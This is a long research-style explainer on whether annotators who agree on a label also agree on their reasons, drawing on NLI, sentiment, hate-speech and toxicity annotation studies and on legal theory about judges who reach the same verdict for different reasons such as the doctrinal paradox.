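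Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it does not distinguish disagreements between similar reasons from disagreements between very different ones. Suppose two annotators use four reason categories equally often and agree on 60 of 100 items. Expected agreement is 0.25, and kappa is 0.47. Merging the four categories into two pairs can raise or lower kappa. If all 40 disagreements were within the merged pairs, kappa rises to 1. If all 40 were between the pairs, raw agreement stays at 0.6 but expected agreement rises to 0.5, so kappa falls to 0.2. A rationale kappa of 0.47 could therefore come from annotators who differ only over fine distinctions or from annotators who reason in fundamentally different ways. The quickest way to tell which is to compute agreement on both the original and the merged categories.

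## Do annotators who agree on textual inference agree on why?

Annotators who agree on a label mostly agree on the general kind of reason for it. When four annotators all chose the same label for an NLI item, any two of them also gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in the VariErr dataset and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. The disagreements are common enough to matter, although some arise from how researchers sorted the reasons. Both datasets consist mainly of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so neither gives a rate for ordinary text.

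### Different reasons for one label in LiveNLI

Jiang and colleagues took the 122 items in LiveNLI from MultiNLI, a large dataset, where five people had labelled each one. Only two of the five had agreed on 60 of the items, three on 50, and all five on 12. The researchers then recruited 48 native English speakers to label the items again and explain their choices. They counted two explanations as different if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. On 16 items, about 13%, people chose the same label but gave very different explanations.

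In one of these, the premise is a remark by someone who gets sick of winter because everything looks so dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. The first explained that the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. The second reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. The first annotator assumes that both sentences are about the same season, so the hypothesis is false if it names a different one. The second guesses at the speaker's tastes without making that assumption. If the hypothesis had been "I'm so sick of Mondays", the first reason might still have favoured contradiction, but the second would no longer apply. A third annotator chose neutral, because the same person might also complain about the heat in summer.

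Annotators can also differ over the main point of a sentence. In another item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. One annotator chose neutral mainly because "most pundits" might be two out of three, which is not a large following. Another also chose neutral, accepting that he might have a following but doubting that his stance was the reason. These reasons are compatible, and the first annotator also mentioned the second point. Jiang and colleagues found differences over the main point in 28 of the 122 items, and these usually led to different labels.

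The highlights show a similar pattern. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, measured how far annotators agreed on which words mattered. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.22 across all the annotators of an item, and between 0.25 and 0.31 among those who had chosen the same label. Sharing a label therefore made little difference to which words annotators marked. However, the highlights were noisy. Many covered whole clauses, and on average the written explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words.

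Three annotators of one item highlighted the same two words, "metaphor" in the premise and "simile" in the hypothesis, but chose three different labels. One thought every metaphor is a simile. Another thought the two are different but that the person described could have produced both, and the third thought calling a metaphor a simile was wrong.

### How often pairs of annotators give the same kind of reason

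The 16 items show that within-label variation exists, but not how likely it is between any two people. Hong and colleagues measured this by following the same four annotators across many items in each dataset and sorting their explanations into the eight LiTEx categories. For LiveNLI, they chose the four people with the most items in common (115), who are annotators A to D from the hunches item.

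VariErr has only four annotators and about 500 items, all from an earlier dataset called ChaosNLI. The annotators could give an item more than one label and wrote one sentence to explain each label, as *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes. Choi (2026) points out in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* that ChaosNLI includes only items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed.

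| How the four labels split | VariErr items | VariErr pairs sharing a category | LiveNLI items | LiveNLI pairs sharing a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 133 | 76% | 25 | 62% |
| Three against one | 88 | 60% | 40 | 56% |
| Two against two | 71 | 56% | 27 | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 12 | 50% | 23 | 54% |

The item counts are calculated from the percentages that Hong and colleagues published. The VariErr percentages fit a total of 304 items, presumably because the calculation excludes items that an annotator gave several labels or none.

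All of these figures are well above chance. If each person's explanations fell into the categories at random, at that person's usual rates, two annotators would match about 23% of the time in VariErr and 18% in LiveNLI. (Chance agreement is somewhat higher between people who share a label, because some categories go with particular labels.)

In VariErr, agreement on the kind of reason falls steadily as the labels diverge. In LiveNLI it hardly falls, and the eight-point difference between groups of 25 and 23 items could easily be due to chance. The 50% for VariErr is even less certain, since it comes from only 12 items.

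Surprisingly, even on the most disputed items, people who chose different labels often gave the same kind of reason. In the bottom row of the table, the labels split two, one and one, so only one of the six pairs shares a label. Even if that pair always shared a category too, the other five pairs would have to share one at least 40% of the time in VariErr, and 45% in LiveNLI, to produce the averages shown.

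Some of the mismatches in the top row are probably sorting errors. For VariErr, the two coders' kappa of 0.792 means they chose the same category about 84% of the time. Explanations that gave the same reason in different words could hardly match much more often than that, and the annotators' explanations matched 76% of the time. The 84% is only a rough ceiling, because one coder sorted the whole dataset and people are usually more consistent with themselves than with each other. In LiveNLI, the coders agreed about 87% of the time and the annotators 62%, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches there.

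Some of the apparent differences between annotators' reasons come from how their explanations were categorized. In one LiveNLI item, the premise is "It is, as you see, highly magnified", and the hypothesis is that it is plain to see that it is amplified. All four annotators chose entailment. Annotator A wrote that magnification is a form of amplification, and annotator D wrote that both words mean the same thing. The coder put A's explanation under inferential knowledge and D's under semantic, although few readers would call these different reasons.

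Two people in the same category can also have different reasons, as B and C did on the hunches item, so agreement on the actual reason could be higher or lower than 76% and 62%.

### Why 13% of items and 24–38% of pairs do not conflict

If 62% to 76% of pairs share a category, 24% to 38% do not. This range is not directly comparable to the 13% that Jiang and colleagues reported, because the two are measures of different things.

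The 13% is the share of items where any of the ten or more annotators gave very different reasons for the same label. The 24% and 38% are shares of pairs drawn from the four annotators, on items where all four chose the same label.

When one of four annotators gives a different kind of reason from the other three, three of the six pairs mismatch. If every item with more than one reason category split this way, VariErr's mismatch rate of 24% would mean that 48% of items had more than one category. If all four annotators gave different kinds of reason on every such item, all six pairs would mismatch, and the share would be only 24%. The share of unanimous items with more than one reason category must therefore be between 24% and 48% in VariErr and, by the same calculation, between 38% and 76% in LiveNLI.

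So on a comparable count of items, the gap between 13% and Hong and colleagues' results becomes wider. The number of annotators cannot explain the gap, since ten people are more likely than four to include someone with an unusual reason. The most likely explanation is that the studies had different rules for what counts as a difference. Jiang and colleagues looked for very different explanations, while Hong and colleagues counted any difference in category, including the one between A and D on magnification.

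In e-SNLI, three people explained each label. *LiTEx* found more than one reason category among their explanations for 613 of 1,002 items, or 61%.

| Dataset | What is counted | What counts as a difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNLI | All items, ten or more annotators each | Very different explanations for the same label | 13% |
| LiveNLI | Pairs among four annotators, unanimous items | Different reason category | 38% |
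| VariErr | Pairs among four annotators, unanimous items | Different reason category | 24% |
| e-SNLI | All items, three explanations each | More than one reason category | 61% |

Converting the e-SNLI figure to pairs of explanations gives a mismatch rate of about 45%, somewhat above the rates for VariErr and LiveNLI. Two of the three pairs mismatch when two explanations share a category, and all three mismatch when each explanation falls in a different category. But the e-SNLI explainers were justifying a label they had been given, so theuses of different categories show how many ways people can defend a label, which may be more than the ways they arrive at it.

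Annotators' reasons vary much more for some labels than for others. In e-SNLI, 78% of entailment items had more than one reason category, compared with 57% of contradiction items and 48% of neutral items. An annotator who chooses neutral can usually just point out that the premise does not mention something, while one who chooses entailment can cite a synonym, a change of sentence structure or a fact about the world.

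This may be one reason the VariErr annotators agreed more often than those in LiveNLI. The four people in VariErr chose neutral for 44% to 59% of their labels. In LiveNLI the range was 26% to 52%. LiveNLI also asked for explanations of a few sentences, while VariErr asked for only one sentence, and a longer explanation gives the coder more points to choose from when picking the most prominent one.

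### Individual habits of reasoning

Some mismatches recur because annotators favour different kinds of reason. In LiveNLI, annotator B relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. B's argument on the hunches item, that authors tend to know their subject, was typical. Annotator D pointed to sentence structure in 22% of explanations, while nobody else did so in more than about 6%.

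The VariErr annotators also differed in the reasons they gave. One cited absence of mention in 44% of explanations and inferential knowledge in 14%, while another cited them in 28% and 30%.

Habits like these limit how often two annotators can agree. B cites inferential knowledge so much more often than D that their categories could match on at most about 60% of explanations. A mismatch between them is therefore weak evidence that an item is ambiguous, because they may understand it the same way and differ only in what they think is worth writing down.

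Annotators also have habits in choosing labels, which may be connected to their habits in explaining them. Only 26% of B's labels were neutral, and only 9% of B's explanations cited absence of mention. Someone who readily fills gaps with background knowledge will think the premise leaves fewer statements open. But B could also prefer definite answers and then look for something to support them.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the VariErr annotators' habits carry over to new items. The researchers converted each label and explanation into a vector and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the vector for the item's text. They then trained a classifier on 250 items and had it identify which of the four annotators had written explanations for another 250. The classifier was right about 57% of the time from a single explanation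 and 96% of the time from the average vector for 50 explanations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing.

The habits are therefore faint in any one explanation but very stable overall. Some of them are habits of writing rather than reasoning, though. A classifier that used only features of writing style, such as length and modal words like "might", identified the annotator from one explanation about 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that annotators are recognizable, which is weaker than showing that they reason in recognizable ways. The category counts from Hong and colleagues are better evidence of recognizable reasoning, although writing style can influence the coder too.

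The mix of reasons might instead depend mostly on the sentences. Choi tested one version of this idea on 498 VariErr items, using the same category codes. Hypotheses with words that change what follows from a sentence, such as "not", "few", "most" and "only", were about as likely as other hypotheses to attract reasons based on logical conflict. At least one annotator gave such a reason on 23% of the items with these words in the hypothesis and on 21% of the others, a difference well within chance. Other properties of the sentences, such as how much background knowledge they call for, could still matter.

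### Does a shared reason predict a shared label better than the reverse?

Hong and colleagues also calculated the two conditional kappas for each pair of annotators. In both datasets, agreement on labels when reason categories matched was higher than agreement on reason categories when labels matched. They conclude that a shared type of reason predicts a shared label better than the reverse, and that reasoning is the main source of variation.

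How annotators reason could plausibly explain this pattern, but a taxonomy alone can also produce it. People who apply the same considerations to the same text should reach the same answer, though people can reach the same answer in different ways.

Suppose there are six equally common reason categories, two for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Two annotators always agree on the label, and each tosses a coin to pick one of its two categories. Their labels match whenever their categories do, but their categories match only half the time when their labels do, which gives a kappa of 0.4 for the categories. This asymmetry is large even though the annotators' random choices are not evidence of how they think.

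The LiTEx categories partly resemble this. Absence of mention occurs mainly with neutral labels in all three datasets. In e-SNLI, logical conflict occurs mainly with contradiction, while the syntactic, semantic and pragmatic categories tend to occur with entailment. Only the two knowledge categories are spread fairly evenly over the labels, so they would provide a fairer test. If two people who both rely on inferential knowledge choose the same label much more often than chance, their shared reason does not merely restate the label.

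The published averages do not support the idea that the asymmetry comes from having eight categories but only three labels. Across all the LiveNLI items in the table above, about 58% of pairs share a category and only 50% share a label. In VariErr, the figures are almost equal, at 66% and 67%.

These averages raise a problem for the finding. The 115 LiveNLI items give 690 pairs, of which about 399 share a category and 347 share a label. The pairs that share both must be a larger fraction of the 347 than of the 399, so a shared label should go with a shared category more often than the reverse. Correcting for chance should widen the gap, since labels match by chance about a third of the time and categories less than a fifth.

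Based on these averages, the LiveNLI asymmetry should run in the opposite direction from the one Hong and colleagues report. The kappas and the averages may cover different sets of pairs, for instance if they differ in how they treat people who chose several labels. Until someone reconciles them, the asymmetry is not a secure finding for LiveNLI. For VariErr, much of it may come from the categories.

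Hong and colleagues' second piece of evidence is also weaker than it looks. They report that the similarity of the explanations' wording and meaning follows category agreement more closely than label agreement. In VariErr, category agreement and average cosine similarity both fall as the labels diverge, so this dataset cannot show which kind of agreement similarity follows more closely. In LiveNLI, items with a two–two split have slightly higher category agreement and slightly more similar explanations than items with a three–one split, but the difference in similarity is less than one percentage point. Some link between category agreement and similarity is also expected, because the coder sorted the same texts whose similarity the study measured.

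### The same person with different evidence

The comparisons so far are between people, who differ in vocabulary and habits as well as in reasoning. Riedler and colleagues instead compared the same people's judgments on different evidence. In their dataset, VariNLI-VE, five people from a pool of 21 judged each of the 225 hypotheses twice, once against the caption and once against the photograph. Each time, they gave a label, a short explanation and a confidence score. Most of the 21 annotators were not native English speakers.

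After annotators saw the photographs, disagreement decreased on 63 items and increased on 85. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five annotators were neutral on whether a hunter was posing with his dog. Once they saw the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because the man was hunting. On another item, three annotators were neutral on whether a dog playing with a football was happy, and two chose entailment. All five kept their labels after seeing the photograph. The neutral annotators thought it hard to tell whether a dog is happy, while the others assumed that a dog at play probably is.

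Riedler and colleagues compared each person's two explanations on the 170 items where the amount or the pattern of disagreement had changed. They counted two explanations as the same if both relied on the same underlying consideration. A second coder checked 101 of the 850 pairs and agreed on 89%, with a kappa of 0.74.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
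| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs are presumably those the coders marked as unclear. Of the 391 pairs in the table that kept the label, 157 (40%) had a different reason.

The 40% reflects variation within one person across two kinds of evidence, so it does not estimate how often two people who agree on a label have different reasons. A photograph shows details that a caption leaves out, and people would be expected to mention some of them. No one judged the same caption twice, so some of the changes may be variation that would also appear if people explained the same judgment on two occasions. The study does show that a person can keep the same label while giving a different reason, so differences between people cannot be the only source of variation in reasons for the same label.

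Riedler and colleagues also filtered the sample twice. They used only hypotheses that earlier annotators had labelled neutral for the caption, because these are the most sensitive to the switch to a photograph. They then left 55 items out of the comparison of explanations. On 27, all five people had moved together from one label to another, and on the other 28 the distribution of labels had not changed. Including these items would have added many pairs with a new label and many with the old one.

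The table contains an asymmetry like the one that Hong and colleagues report. Of the 248 pairs that kept the reason, 234 (94%) also kept the label, but only 60% of the 391 that kept the label also kept the reason. Here the coders compared the explanations directly, without a taxonomy tying reasons to labels, but the same arithmetic applies. The first percentage is higher because people kept their labels more often than their reasons. With only three labels to choose from, new evidence can easily change what a person mentions without changing the answer.

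## Do reasons diverge more than labels for sentiment and hateful language?

Reasons diverge far more than labels for film reviews, where readers agreed almost perfectly on whether a review was positive or negative but only loosely on which words made it so. But people often disagree about the label when they judge online abuse, so their agreement on reasons can look about as high as their agreement on labels. A small follow-up study of toxic comments also suggests that many of the differing reasons are compatible.

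### Film reviews: one label, many highlights

In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), 332 people labeled the same ten film reviews as positive or negative. After choosing each label, they highlighted the words that supported it. The researchers varied the instructions and the highlighting tool, and compared 18 participants per version.

On six reviews, every participant in every version chose the same label. On the other four, the label alpha was at least 0.8, about what a single dissenter among 18 would produce. The alpha for highlights was far lower, averaging between 0.28 and 0.35 among people who had the same instructions and could highlight several words at once by dragging the mouse.

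The labels were easy by design, since annotators had only two options and the reviews came from a collection of strongly positive and strongly negative ones. The gap between label agreement and rationale agreement is therefore probably close to the largest a study could find.

Many differences in highlighting do not seem to reflect different reasons. One short review calls the film the "worst movie I have seen". In the last round of the experiment, all the participants who gave rationales highlighted "worst", but they differed over the rest of the phrase. Half of those who could highlight by dragging the mouse marked all five words. Only 3 of 18 did so when they had to click each word separately, and 1 of 18 when the instructions asked for words instead of "words and phrases". Someone who marks only "worst" and someone who marks the whole phrase have an IoU of 0.2, although both object to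 the same thing.

Participants also differed in how much they highlighted. Under one typical set of instructions, a quarter of them marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. A person from the first group and a person from the second can't have an IoU above 0.5 over the ten reviews, even if the second marked every word the first did.

Participants also differed on what counts as evidence. The same review ends with a joke that the only reason to watch the film would be if all other films and television had been destroyed. A few participants highlighted most of the sentence. Most of those who had to click word by word marked just "destroyed", and many of the others marked nothing in the sentence. The joke criticizes the film only indirectly, and people seem to have disagreed about whether indirect criticism was worth marking.

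Sullivan and colleagues also counted how many people had highlighted each word, and compared the counts between different instructions. With three randomly chosen participants per version, the counts correlated at 0.56 to 0.65. With all 18, the correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.95. Averaging alone can explain the rise. If the highlights of two individuals correlate at r, the standard formula for averages of n people is

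correlation between groups = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at one third, this gives 0.60 for groups of three and 0.90 for groups of 18. The pattern across groups can therefore be very stable even when individuals agree little with each other. The stability shows that the wording of the instructions mattered little, but individuals may still have disagreed, because two camps of constant size would also produce stable counts.

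Shared highlights can also mislead because the same word can be evidence for opposite labels. In some versions, participants marked evidence for both the label they chose and the one they rejected. In two of these versions, over 70% of participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. In "not very interesting", for example, the whole phrase counts against the film, but "interesting" alone counts in its favour.

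### Hate speech: the label is the harder part

The two hate-speech datasets that Muscato and colleagues analysed do not have the same gap.

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab | About 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments |
| Labels | Hateful, offensive, normal | Offensive, not offensive |
| Annotators per item | Three crowdworkers | Two experts |
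| Label alpha | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Highlight alpha | 0.49 | 0.62 |

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the English dataset, reports a slightly higher label alpha of 0.46. How the researchers collected the highlights matters more than this difference. Three people labelled each post, and the majority label became final. Two or three people then marked the words that could justify the final label, but only in the 11,415 posts where that label was "hateful" or "offensive". The researchers tried to use the original annotators for this step but could not always do so.

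An annotator who had voted for "offensive" might therefore have had to justify "hateful", and some annotators highlighted posts they had never labelled. As with e-SNLI, the highlights record how people justify a label they were given. The highlight alpha of 0.49 measures agreement on that task for just over half of the posts. It can't show whether people who chose the same label did so for the same reason.

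The posts themselves probably made the highlighting easier. Mathew and colleagues found them by searching for terms from lists of abusive and hateful words, so many of the posts contain a slur or insult that stands out much as "worst" does in a film review. The three words highlighted most often in offensive posts appear in 47% of those posts.

Annotators can agree that a slur matters but may still disagree about whether the post is hateful or merely offensive. Pachinger and colleagues (2025) found in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* that annotators of offensive comments often disagreed because they interpreted borderline toxicity differently. They also disagreed over words acceptable in some contexts and inappropriate in others.

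Some of the label disagreement in HateXplain may be error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model had contradicted the dataset's label and judged 335 (56%) problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the line between "offensive" and "hateful" was inconsistent. The 56% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because the review covered only posts where the model and the label differed.

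Muscato and colleagues give an example in which the highlights overlap but the labels differ. The post attacks supporters of immigration as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hateful and one labelled it offensive, and all three highlighted "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". The highlights of the two who agreed on the label have an IoU of 0.83. The third annotator's highlights have an IoU of 0.56 with one of theirs and 0.44 with the other, and only the third annotator marked "idiot". That word, as a simple insult, would fit the label "offensive", but the majority label was "hateful", so the third annotator may have been justifying a label that someone else had chosen.

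HateBRXplain takes its labels from an earlier corpus, *HateBR* (2021), in which specialists labelled 7,000 comments, half of them offensive. A later project added the highlights, so here too the person explaining a label may not be the one who chose it. Label agreement is higher than in HateXplain, as expected when experts choose between two options.

Muscato and colleagues report that annotators' highlights had an average IoU of 0.35 in one dataset, apparently HateXplain, and 0.67 in the other, apparently the Portuguese HateBRXplain. The second figure is about as high as the overlap Hong and colleagues found between new and original highlights for the same explanation, so those annotators could have fully agreed on their reasons. Neither dataset can show that reasons diverge more than labels, especially since the two alphas measure agreement over different units.

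### Comparing age and ethnic groups

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, avoided the problem of assigned labels by having annotators justify their own choices. They compared highlights only on items where everyone had chosen the same label. The annotators came from six groups, which combined two age bands (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and white). One person from each group annotated each item, and the 744 annotators did about ten items each.

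| Dataset | Task | Items | All six chose the same label | Token F1 between groups on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Sentiment of customer reviews | 480 | 209 (44%) | 0.60–0.67 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film-review excerpts | 263 | 152 (58%) | 0.52–0.64 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 500 | 161 (32%) | 0.41–0.52 |

The near-unanimous labels in the film-review experiment are evidently not typical of sentiment labelling. Here all six annotators agreed on only about half the sentiment items, even though each item had originally been labelled positive or negative. The texts were shorter than full reviews, and annotators could answer that a text had no sentiment.

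Annotators who agreed on the label still differed in which words they highlighted. They marked about 30% to 33% of the words, so random highlights of that length would have an F1 of about 0.3. The DynaSent scores are roughly twice that, while the lowest CoS-E scores are not far above it.

Annotators' rationales may overlap little on common-sense questions because several clues together support one answer. One question asks where people would be standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person could mark "people standing" and another "a line outside". These reasons are compatible, and neither includes the background knowledge that people queue for buses.

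The differences between groups are small. When the researchers compared each group with randomly chosen members of the others, average F1 ranged from 0.54 for young Black annotators to 0.58 for both groups of white annotators. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that what counts as a rationale depends on people's social background. Their design gives only weak support for this, because no item had two annotators from the same group, and two older white annotators might also have reached only about 0.6 with each other. The study is much better evidence that rationales differ between individuals who agree on a label than that they differ between demographic groups.

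### ToxiREX: agreement on what a toxic comment implies

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected structured rationales instead of highlights, using a scheme they set out in *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*. Their test set contains almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with three annotators for each language. The annotators saw each comment within its thread and first decided whether it might be toxic. If they thought it was toxic for more than its rude words, they wrote one sentence stating its main toxic implication.

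The annotators then answered set questions about that implication, including whom it was about (the subject), whether it was negative, neutral or positive (its polarity), and what type of claim it made, such as one about behaviour or an inherent quality. Schouten and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question | Average kappa | Range across languages |
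|---|---|---|
| Might the comment be toxic? | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Whom is the implication about? | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.81 |
| What type of claim is it? | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| What is its polarity? | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.29 |

The last three rows cover only comments in which all three annotators saw a toxic implication. Even there, the annotators agreed less on what a comment implied than on whether it might be toxic. This looks like the pattern in the film reviews, but the figures come from only 19 to 62 comments per language, which may partly explain why kappa for the subject was 0.03 in Turkish and 0.81 in Dutch.

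The polarity kappas are low partly because kappa tends to fall when some categories are rare. About 85% of all polarity answers were negative, as were 95% of those in Turkish. The Turkish kappa of −0.02 suggests raw agreement of about 90%, if the 19 comments used to calculate it had a similar mix of answers. German and Dutch, where about 90% of answers were negative, also have polarity kappas just below zero.

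Rarity explains less of the result in English, where kappa was just 0.11 even though only 69% of polarity answers were negative. It also doesn't explain the low agreement on the type of claim well, since the most common type, a claim about behaviour, made up only about half of the answers.

Annotators' answers may also have differed because a comment can have several toxic implications, and each annotator chose one as the main implication before answering the questions. Two annotators who chose different implications could give different subjects and types of claim without disagreeing about the comment.

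### How many of the differences were real disagreements?

Schouten and colleagues had the three English annotators review their disagreements on 47 comments that they had all agreed contained a toxic implication. The annotators could see each other's answers as they corrected their own mistakes and sorted the remaining differences by cause. They called a difference "orthogonal" if all the answers were correct, meaning the reasons were compatible. They settled the final categories partly by majority vote and partly by discussion.

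| Part of the implication | All three gave the same answer | After correcting errors | Also counting compatible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 68% | 74% | 85% |
| Type of claim | 38% | 49% | 72% |
| Polarity | 55% | 77% | 79% |
| Time (past, present or future) | 34% | 38% | 77% |
| The whole implication | 4% | 11% | 43% |

One comment links an earthquake in Turkey to the country's move away from secularism under President Erdoğan. Its writer doubts that God is punishing the Turks but hopes they will think so. One annotator recorded that harm comes to Muslim Turks, another that Erdoğan behaves badly, and the third that Erdoğan's government behaved badly. These answers differ in subject and type of claim, but the comment implies all three, and the annotators accepted one another's answers.

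Compatible answers explain much of the disagreement about the type of claim and most of that about time, but almost none of that about polarity. Disagreement about polarity came mainly from error, which affected about a fifth of the comments even though the annotators were experts. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes noise of this kind, which more context or time can reduce, from differences of opinion, which remain. The English polarity kappa of 0.11 is therefore mostly not a sign of deep differences in values.

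Schouten and colleagues emphasize that many apparent disagreements were not real, but even after the annotators had corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, they still differed on the whole implication of 57% of the comments (bottom row of the table). For most of these, they regarded the other readings as valid alternatives. One such comment criticized Donald Trump's supporters, and the annotators differed over whether its target was far-right Republicans, the Republican Party or Republicans in general. For about a fifth of the 47 comments, they could not explain the difference as an error, compatible answers or valid alternatives, usually because one annotator rejected another's interpretation.

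The review probably overstates how many differences were harmless. The annotators judged their own disagreements and could see their colleagues' answers. Calling a colleague's answer "also correct" is easier than rejecting it, and some of the "errors" may have been annotators changing their minds in order to agree. A better test would use independent judges who did not know who wrote each answer. The sample was also small, covered only English and excluded comments whose toxicity was disputed.

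### How to read a low rationale score

Most measures of rationale agreement count two reasons as a mismatch whether one annotator rejects the other's reason or just didn't mention it. A low score therefore shows that people gave different reasons, but not that they would dispute each other's. In the ToxiREX review, the share of comments with a full match rose from 4% to 43% without anyone changing how they understood the task.

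This matters most when annotators can choose among several pieces of evidence, as in the film reviews, where the highlight alpha was about 0.3. A participant who marked "worst" but not "so bad" would almost certainly agree that "so bad" is also a criticism. If Sullivan and colleagues had shown participants one another's highlights and asked whether these supported the label, they might have agreed almost as much as they did on the labels. Nobody ran that test, so we can't tell from the alpha how much the participants' reasons conflicted.

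The same caution applies to textual inference. When two annotators give different categories of reasons for the same label, each may have written down just one of several correct reasons. Asking for a single main reason makes such mismatches more likely, as it did when the ToxiREX annotators chose a main implication.

However, annotators can find each other's reasons compatible without sharing them. The annotators of the earthquake comment accepted each other's answers after seeing them, but each may have called the comment toxic for a different reason. If the writer had criticized Erdoğan without mentioning divine punishment, the annotator who recorded harm to Muslim Turks might no longer have called the comment toxic, while the other two might still have.

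## What do legal judgments show about agreeing without shared reasons?

Legal judgments show that a majority can agree on an outcome even though most of the group rejects each reason for it. Two judges can reach the same verdict for reasons that contradict each other, whereas the annotators of toxic comments often gave reasons that could all be correct. There is less evidence on how often legal experts' reasons differ in practice. Two experts on human rights law seem to have usually predicted the same outcomes, but the facts they chose to support those outcomes overlapped only weakly.

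Courts normally have to give reasons as well as an outcome, and several judges often decide a case together. In many courts, a judge who accepts the outcome but rejects the majority's reasoning can write a concurring opinion. These opinions record disagreement about reasons, which label agreement does not measure.

*Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), a study of how groups of judges decide cases, distinguishes judgments from preferences. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong. But if one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one is wrong, and each has some reason to reconsider. Most legal theories treat court decisions as judgments. In annotation, an NLI label is a judgment, while a choice between two chatbot responses could be either, depending on the instructions.

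### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) describes incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept an outcome, and usually a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory. People may want to protect endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein argues that such agreements suit courts because judges have many cases, little time and deep disagreements about principle. They can decide a case without resolving those disagreements or attacking one another's basic commitments. One objection is that the agreement may not guide the next case. If a species had no ecological role and no medical use, only the people who believe in duties to nature would still have their original reason to protect it.

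The objection is weaker when people also share a rule. In another of Sunstein's examples, people agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense and that it applies to a particular driver, without much of a theory of punishment. The same rule will settle the next ordinary speeding case, but it may not settle the case of a driver taking someone to hospital, where people have to consider what the limit is for.

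Two judges who agree in this way share a reason at one level. Both would say that the driver exceeded the limit, but they might give different answers if asked why there should be a limit. Rationale agreement therefore depends on how far back researchers ask people to trace their reasons, as well as on how finely the researchers divide those reasons.

### The doctrinal paradox

Sunstein's judges can at least accept the same narrow reason. In the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager identified, the judges in the majority may not share even that. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

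| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on the outcome, but loses if it votes on each condition and then applies the law, because a majority accepts each condition. The law doesn't specify which procedure to use, even though the outcome depends on it.

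Judges 1 and 2 agree on the outcome but on neither condition. Judge 1 thinks there was a valid contract and no breach, while judge 2 thinks there was a breach but no valid contract. Judge 3 disagrees with both of them about the outcome but shares one finding with each. In this example, the only pair with the same label has the least agreement on reasons.

The outcome is also a poor guide to later cases. Suppose the same contract comes before the court again, and this time everyone accepts that the defendant's behaviour would breach it. Judges 1 and 3 find the defendant liable. In a third case, everyone accepts that the contract is valid, and the defendant has behaved as in the first case. Judges 2 and 3 find the defendant liable. The second decision implies that the original contract was valid, and the third that the original behaviour was a breach, so together they imply that the first defendant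 should have lost.

None of the judges has changed their mind or contradicted themselves. Kornhauser and Sager argue that a court will treat cases consistently if each of its judges does, but its decisions may still not form a coherent body of law. Coherence depends on how far the judges share criteria. The three decisions also show why agreement on an outcome can't establish that judges share a concept unless they are tested on new cases.

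Ordinary judges can produce this pattern. If each of the three answered both questions by tossing a coin, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of answers. The paradox occurs in six of these, or about 9%, where one judge accepts both conditions and the other two each accept only one, different from each other's. Real judges respond to the same evidence and arguments, so this is not an estimate of how often courts face the problem.

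List and Pettit prove that the difficulty goes beyond simple majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all four of the following: accept any combination of rational individual views, count every member equally, treat every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective answers. A group has to give up at least one of these. For example, if it lets votes on the conditions determine the outcome, it ignores the majority's view of the outcome itself.

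### A majority for the outcome but not for any reason

The paradox also arises when either of two reasons is enough, for example when a court must cancel a contract that one party signed because of deception or threats.

| | Deception? | Threats? | Cancel the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
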